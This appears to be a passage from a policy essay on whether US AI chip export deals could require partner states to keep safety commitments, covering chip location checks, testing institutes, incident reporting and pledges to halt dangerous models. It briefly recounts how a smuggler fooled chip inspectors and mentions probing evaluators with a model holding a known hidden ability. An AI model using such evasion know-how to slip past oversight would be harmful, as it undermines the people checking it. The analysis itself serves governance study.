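None of the nine makes access depend on whether a partner state has its own AI safety rules. The Diffusion Rule came closest because it required secure storage of model weights, which serves safety as well as American interests. But it placed that duty on data centre operators rather than on partner states, and the US government dropped the rule before it took effect.

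Some of the sorting is debatable. Keeping American chips from Chinese companies might improve safety if those companies would otherwise have trained more dangerous models, and American officials see the controls as a way to reduce danger. But this argument assumes the risk comes from who develops the models, and it doesn't account for what approved companies might build.

The deals lack safety conditions even though Washington seems to have had the leverage to get them. The UAE wanted American chips enough to promise enormous matching investment and to accept a rule that pressed its leading AI company to become American. A testing institute with a few dozen staff would have cost very little by comparison. Washington could probably have had one by asking, but it would have been asking a partner for public oversight of AI while urging 35 governments to concentrate on opportunity.

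## Which AI safety commitments could be checked, and which would be dropped

Even if the UAE had opened a testing institute in return for its chips, it is hard to say whether the institute would still be doing useful work ten years later. The EU's experience suggests looking at how easily outsiders can see a breach and how much keeping the commitment would hurt the people in power.

Under the earlier test, continued compliance depends partly on whether anyone would notice a breach, since an unnoticed breach can't be punished. It also depends on how much complying would burden ministers and their allies, which may be very different from the burden on the country.

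New EU members applied telecoms rules, which were easy to check and which ministers had little reason to resist, about as well as older members did. Ministers also had little reason to resist rules on equality at work, but breaches were harder to see, and the "dead letters" pattern, in which rules are adopted but not enforced, was strongest there. The Hungarian government's takeover of the courts was visible to everyone, but Orbán went ahead because independent courts threatened his power. Visibility therefore seems to help most with rules that leaders have little reason to break.

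The table puts four possible commitments through the same questions. The answers are judgements and would vary from country to country.

| Promise | Who can check it | What a breach gains | Who would defend it at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips stay at declared sites | The chipmaker and visiting inspectors, fairly well | Money from selling chips to banned buyers | Data-centre operators that want to buy more chips |
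| An independent institute tests models | Anyone can see that it exists, but only experts can judge its tests | A small saving, and no awkward findings about a favoured company | Its staff, other researchers and any ministry that uses its results |
| Developers report serious incidents | Mostly the developer's own employees | Less embarrassment and fewer lawsuits | Insurers, business customers and campaigners |
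| Nobody trains or releases a model judged too dangerous | Anyone can see a release, but few can see training | Possibly a lead over foreign rivals, in business or in war | Few organised groups |

### Keeping chips at declared sites

In 2024 American officials had no reliable way to tell who held a chip after export. CNAS described a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

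Better tools are now coming into use. Nvidia announced tighter safeguards on 30 November 2026, as Congress prepared to ask the company's chief executive how its advanced chips had ended up in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026). Neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. It verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products so that the Commerce Department can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

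Only a year earlier, Nvidia was still building its location software (Reuters, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, 2025), and customers could choose whether to use it (Outlook Business, *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*). But the new requirement covers only neoclouds, so it may not apply to a government that runs its own data centre.

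Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. In March 2026, the chip industry's American trade association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could carry them out, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's November announcement makes Foster's account more believable. The bill was not yet law in early December, although the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had just backed a group of chip measures for the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures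 for Defense Bill* (2026).

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could choose on-site audits instead of location signals, and that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits, which need not be random. The difference is large. Suppose a country declares 20 sites, and the owner of one has secretly sold its chips. If inspectors visit two sites a year at random and without warning, the chance that they reach the empty one within five years is

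1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41%

If inspectors announce their visits, the owner can fill the racks for the day, and the chance of detection may be close to zero. Regular location signals should work better than either kind of visit, as long as the owner cannot fake them.

More ambitious checks are still proposals. Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and expect intelligence agencies to search for secret sites. They accept that small amounts of computing power would go undetected, but think this would probably not matter for the most powerful models, which need far more. Inspectors with such a register could be fairly confident about where a country's chips were, but would need other methods to find out what the chips were computing.

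### Running an independent testing institute

Outsiders can count an institute's staff and read its reports, but they will find it much harder to judge whether its tests are any good. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the wording of a prompt can significantly alter a model's results, and that nobody can foresee every situation in which a model might do harm. Britain's institute has written that its evaluations cannot certify a system as "safe".

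Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon if it cannot answer hard questions about biology, but is not necessarily dangerous if it can. Anthropic (2026) could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low because its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and an extensive laboratory trial did not settle whether it was.

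A supplier could still learn something about a partner's institute by sending it a model with a known hidden ability and seeing whether the evaluators found it. None of the access deals described earlier provides for this.

Britain and the United States both kept their AI safety institutes after a change of government, though no foreign supplier required them to. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 under a Conservative government. Labour won the 2024 election, and in February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus to crime and national security. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute it had inherited from President Biden as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A year later, American officials were still arranging early tests of Anthropic's models.

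Both institutes survived a change of government, but both dropped the word "safety" from their names. They seem to have lasted partly because security officials wanted their findings. Both countries are rich and had strong reasons of their own to test models, so they are weak evidence about a state that opened an institute to satisfy a chip supplier. Still, their experience suggests that such a state's institute would be more likely to last if a powerful ministry came to depend on its results, though it might then neglect risks the ministry did not care about.

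### Reporting serious incidents

Outsiders cannot tell a year in which companies hide every incident from a year without incidents. Public counts help only a little. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites an OECD monitor in which documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. More accidents, wider use of AI and closer press attention could all produce such a rise.

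If a supplier knew how many incidents to expect, silence would be informative. Suppose a country's developers really had three serious incidents a year on average, occurring independently. The chance of a year with none would be

e<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 5%

and several empty years in a row would be strong evidence of hiding. Since nobody knows the true rate, a government can always say that its companies are careful.

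Employees are therefore the most important witnesses. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the safety policies that twelve AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Only four, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft and xAI, made strong promises about letting staff report breaches of the policy. Companies can also weaken their promises to tell the authorities. In February 2025 xAI's policy committed it to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August the wording was "we may notify". A supplier that wanted a reporting law to work would do well to ask for legal protection for whistleblowers too.

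### Refraining from dangerous models

A government that promises to hold back dangerous models has to find out what its companies are training, decide which models are too dangerous, and stop a project in which the country may have invested heavily. One company's experience shows how hard it is to keep such a promise alone.

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause development and deployment if a model became dangerous before the company had adequate safeguards. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also said that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and it could not meet some of the stricter security requirements without help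 from governments and other companies.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. They add that the policy had an escape clause for cases in which competitors were less careful, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The company kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular reports on its models' risks, but Williams and Freund note that it still largely evaluates itself.

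So Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already paid for and dropped the promise that might have stopped its main business. Unlike a company, a state can bind every developer on its territory, so none of them would fall behind a domestic rival, but it can't bind foreign developers. A government that expected a hostile neighbour to build the same model would face even stronger pressure to drop such a promise than Anthropic did.

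### Promises that earned no access

Other companies have made safety promises without receiving chips or market access in return. Sixteen companies signed eight commitments to the Biden administration, most of them joining in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%.

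Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the American institute direct access to their models. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and none scored above 66.7%. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The average cannot have exceeded 5 × 66.7 / 16, or about 21%, so 17% must be the right figure.

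The study counts only public evidence, so a company that guards its weights well but keeps its security arrangements secret scores the same as a careless one. The low scores show that the public cannot tell whether companies protect their weights. That is a serious weakness in a commitment, even though the scores don't establish that companies break the promises outsiders can't check.

Stelling and colleagues rated the promises in the companies' Seoul policies, not the companies' conduct. On 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so stronger promises were possible. Most policies left pausing to the company's discretion, with phrases such as "may consider".

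G42, the Emirati company that can now import chips without a licence, scored 90% for its promise of yearly external audits, the highest of the twelve. A supplier that wanted a safety condition could build on that promise. But Stelling and colleagues warn that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

California now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published policy. This gives companies more reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less. A supplier would avoid that problem by writing the standard itself.

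The two studies show that voluntary promises are often vague and hard to verify. Neither compares these companies with others that had to keep similar promises to get chips or customers, so the studies don't show how much better conditional access would work.

### When the rule goes out of date

An AI test may stop being useful within a year or two, whereas a toy-safety standard can protect children for decades. A state could therefore keep its promise exactly and still fail to make anyone safer. Anthropic found that more powerful models were available by the time its longer biological studies finished. Lists of dangers also go out of date, yet nine of the twelve companies in the Seoul study scored zero on whether they had committed to look for risks that nobody had yet identified.

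The natural response is to build updates into the deal. One draft treaty that Scholefield and colleagues review would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the limit on training compute. The EU's AI Act lets officials revise its compute threshold without passing a new law. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each update to the rules on their proposed chips should expire, so that nobody could keep using an old version indefinitely.

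Updating safety tests can be a condition of access, but how easily outsiders can see a breach depends on how the condition is worded. "Keep your tests current" is so vague that a government could nearly always claim to have complied. A deadline would be clearer. If the state had to adopt each new version of a shared set of tests within six months, the supplier could count late adoptions, much as the European Commission counts directives that member states are late putting into national law. Most new EU members did reasonably well on that kind of check.

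Member states also had a vote on the directives. A state that buys chips, by contrast, would have to accept updates its supplier wrote, perhaps years after delivery, when the buyer had less to gain by agreeing. Giving buyers a say in the updates would make them easier to defend at home, though buyers might use it to weaken the updates.

A company can weaken a safety rule when it updates its policy, even without outside pressure. Google DeepMind's policy once set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Stelling and colleagues found that the next version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". An agreement could require outside review of any change that makes a rule less demanding or less precise.

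### One partner state, before and after

Suppose a democracy with a coalition government signs an agreement in 2027, makes all four promises, and receives American chips until 2029. It has a dozen data centres and one national AI company. The state owns a third of the company, whose models are about a year behind the frontier. By 2034, the country has enough computing power for most purposes and can buy more from a second supplier.

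| Promise | Before access | Five years after the last delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at declared sites | Inference: it registers every site and accepts location checks | Inference: nearly all the working chips are still where they should be |
| Testing institute | Inference: it opens one with a few dozen staff and a respected director | Inference: the institute survives, smaller and more focused on security, and avoids conflict with the national company |
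| Incident reporting | Inference: it passes the law, and companies file a few minor reports | Inference: the law remains, but companies seldom report anything serious |
| No dangerous models | Inference: it agrees in general terms, since no project is yet at stake | Inference: it reinterprets the promise the first time the promise would stop the national company |

The inference about chips is the safest. Operators that still want American hardware would gain little by cheating, and old chips earn less on the black market each year. The temptation to cheat would be greatest soon after delivery, when the chips were new, but the state would still want the next batch then. Renting chips to banned customers would be a bigger worry than moving them, because a location check would not reveal it.

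The institute might do better than the table suggests if the security services used its results, though a minister could still quietly underfund it. Incident reporting would probably do no better than the EU's workplace equality rules, where victims of discrimination at least had a reason to complain.

The last inference is the least certain, because the promise might never be tested. A company a year behind the frontier may not build anything that experts in 2034 consider unusually dangerous. But its ordinary products might be alarming by the standards of 2027. A government that had never updated its definition would then have to stop them or ignore its own rule, and it would probably ignore the rule.

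A serious accident at home might change the outlook by giving safety commitments the organised defenders that the reporting law lacked. The best evidence that these inferences are too pessimistic would be an institute delaying a release by the national company in 2034 and still having its full budget in 2035.
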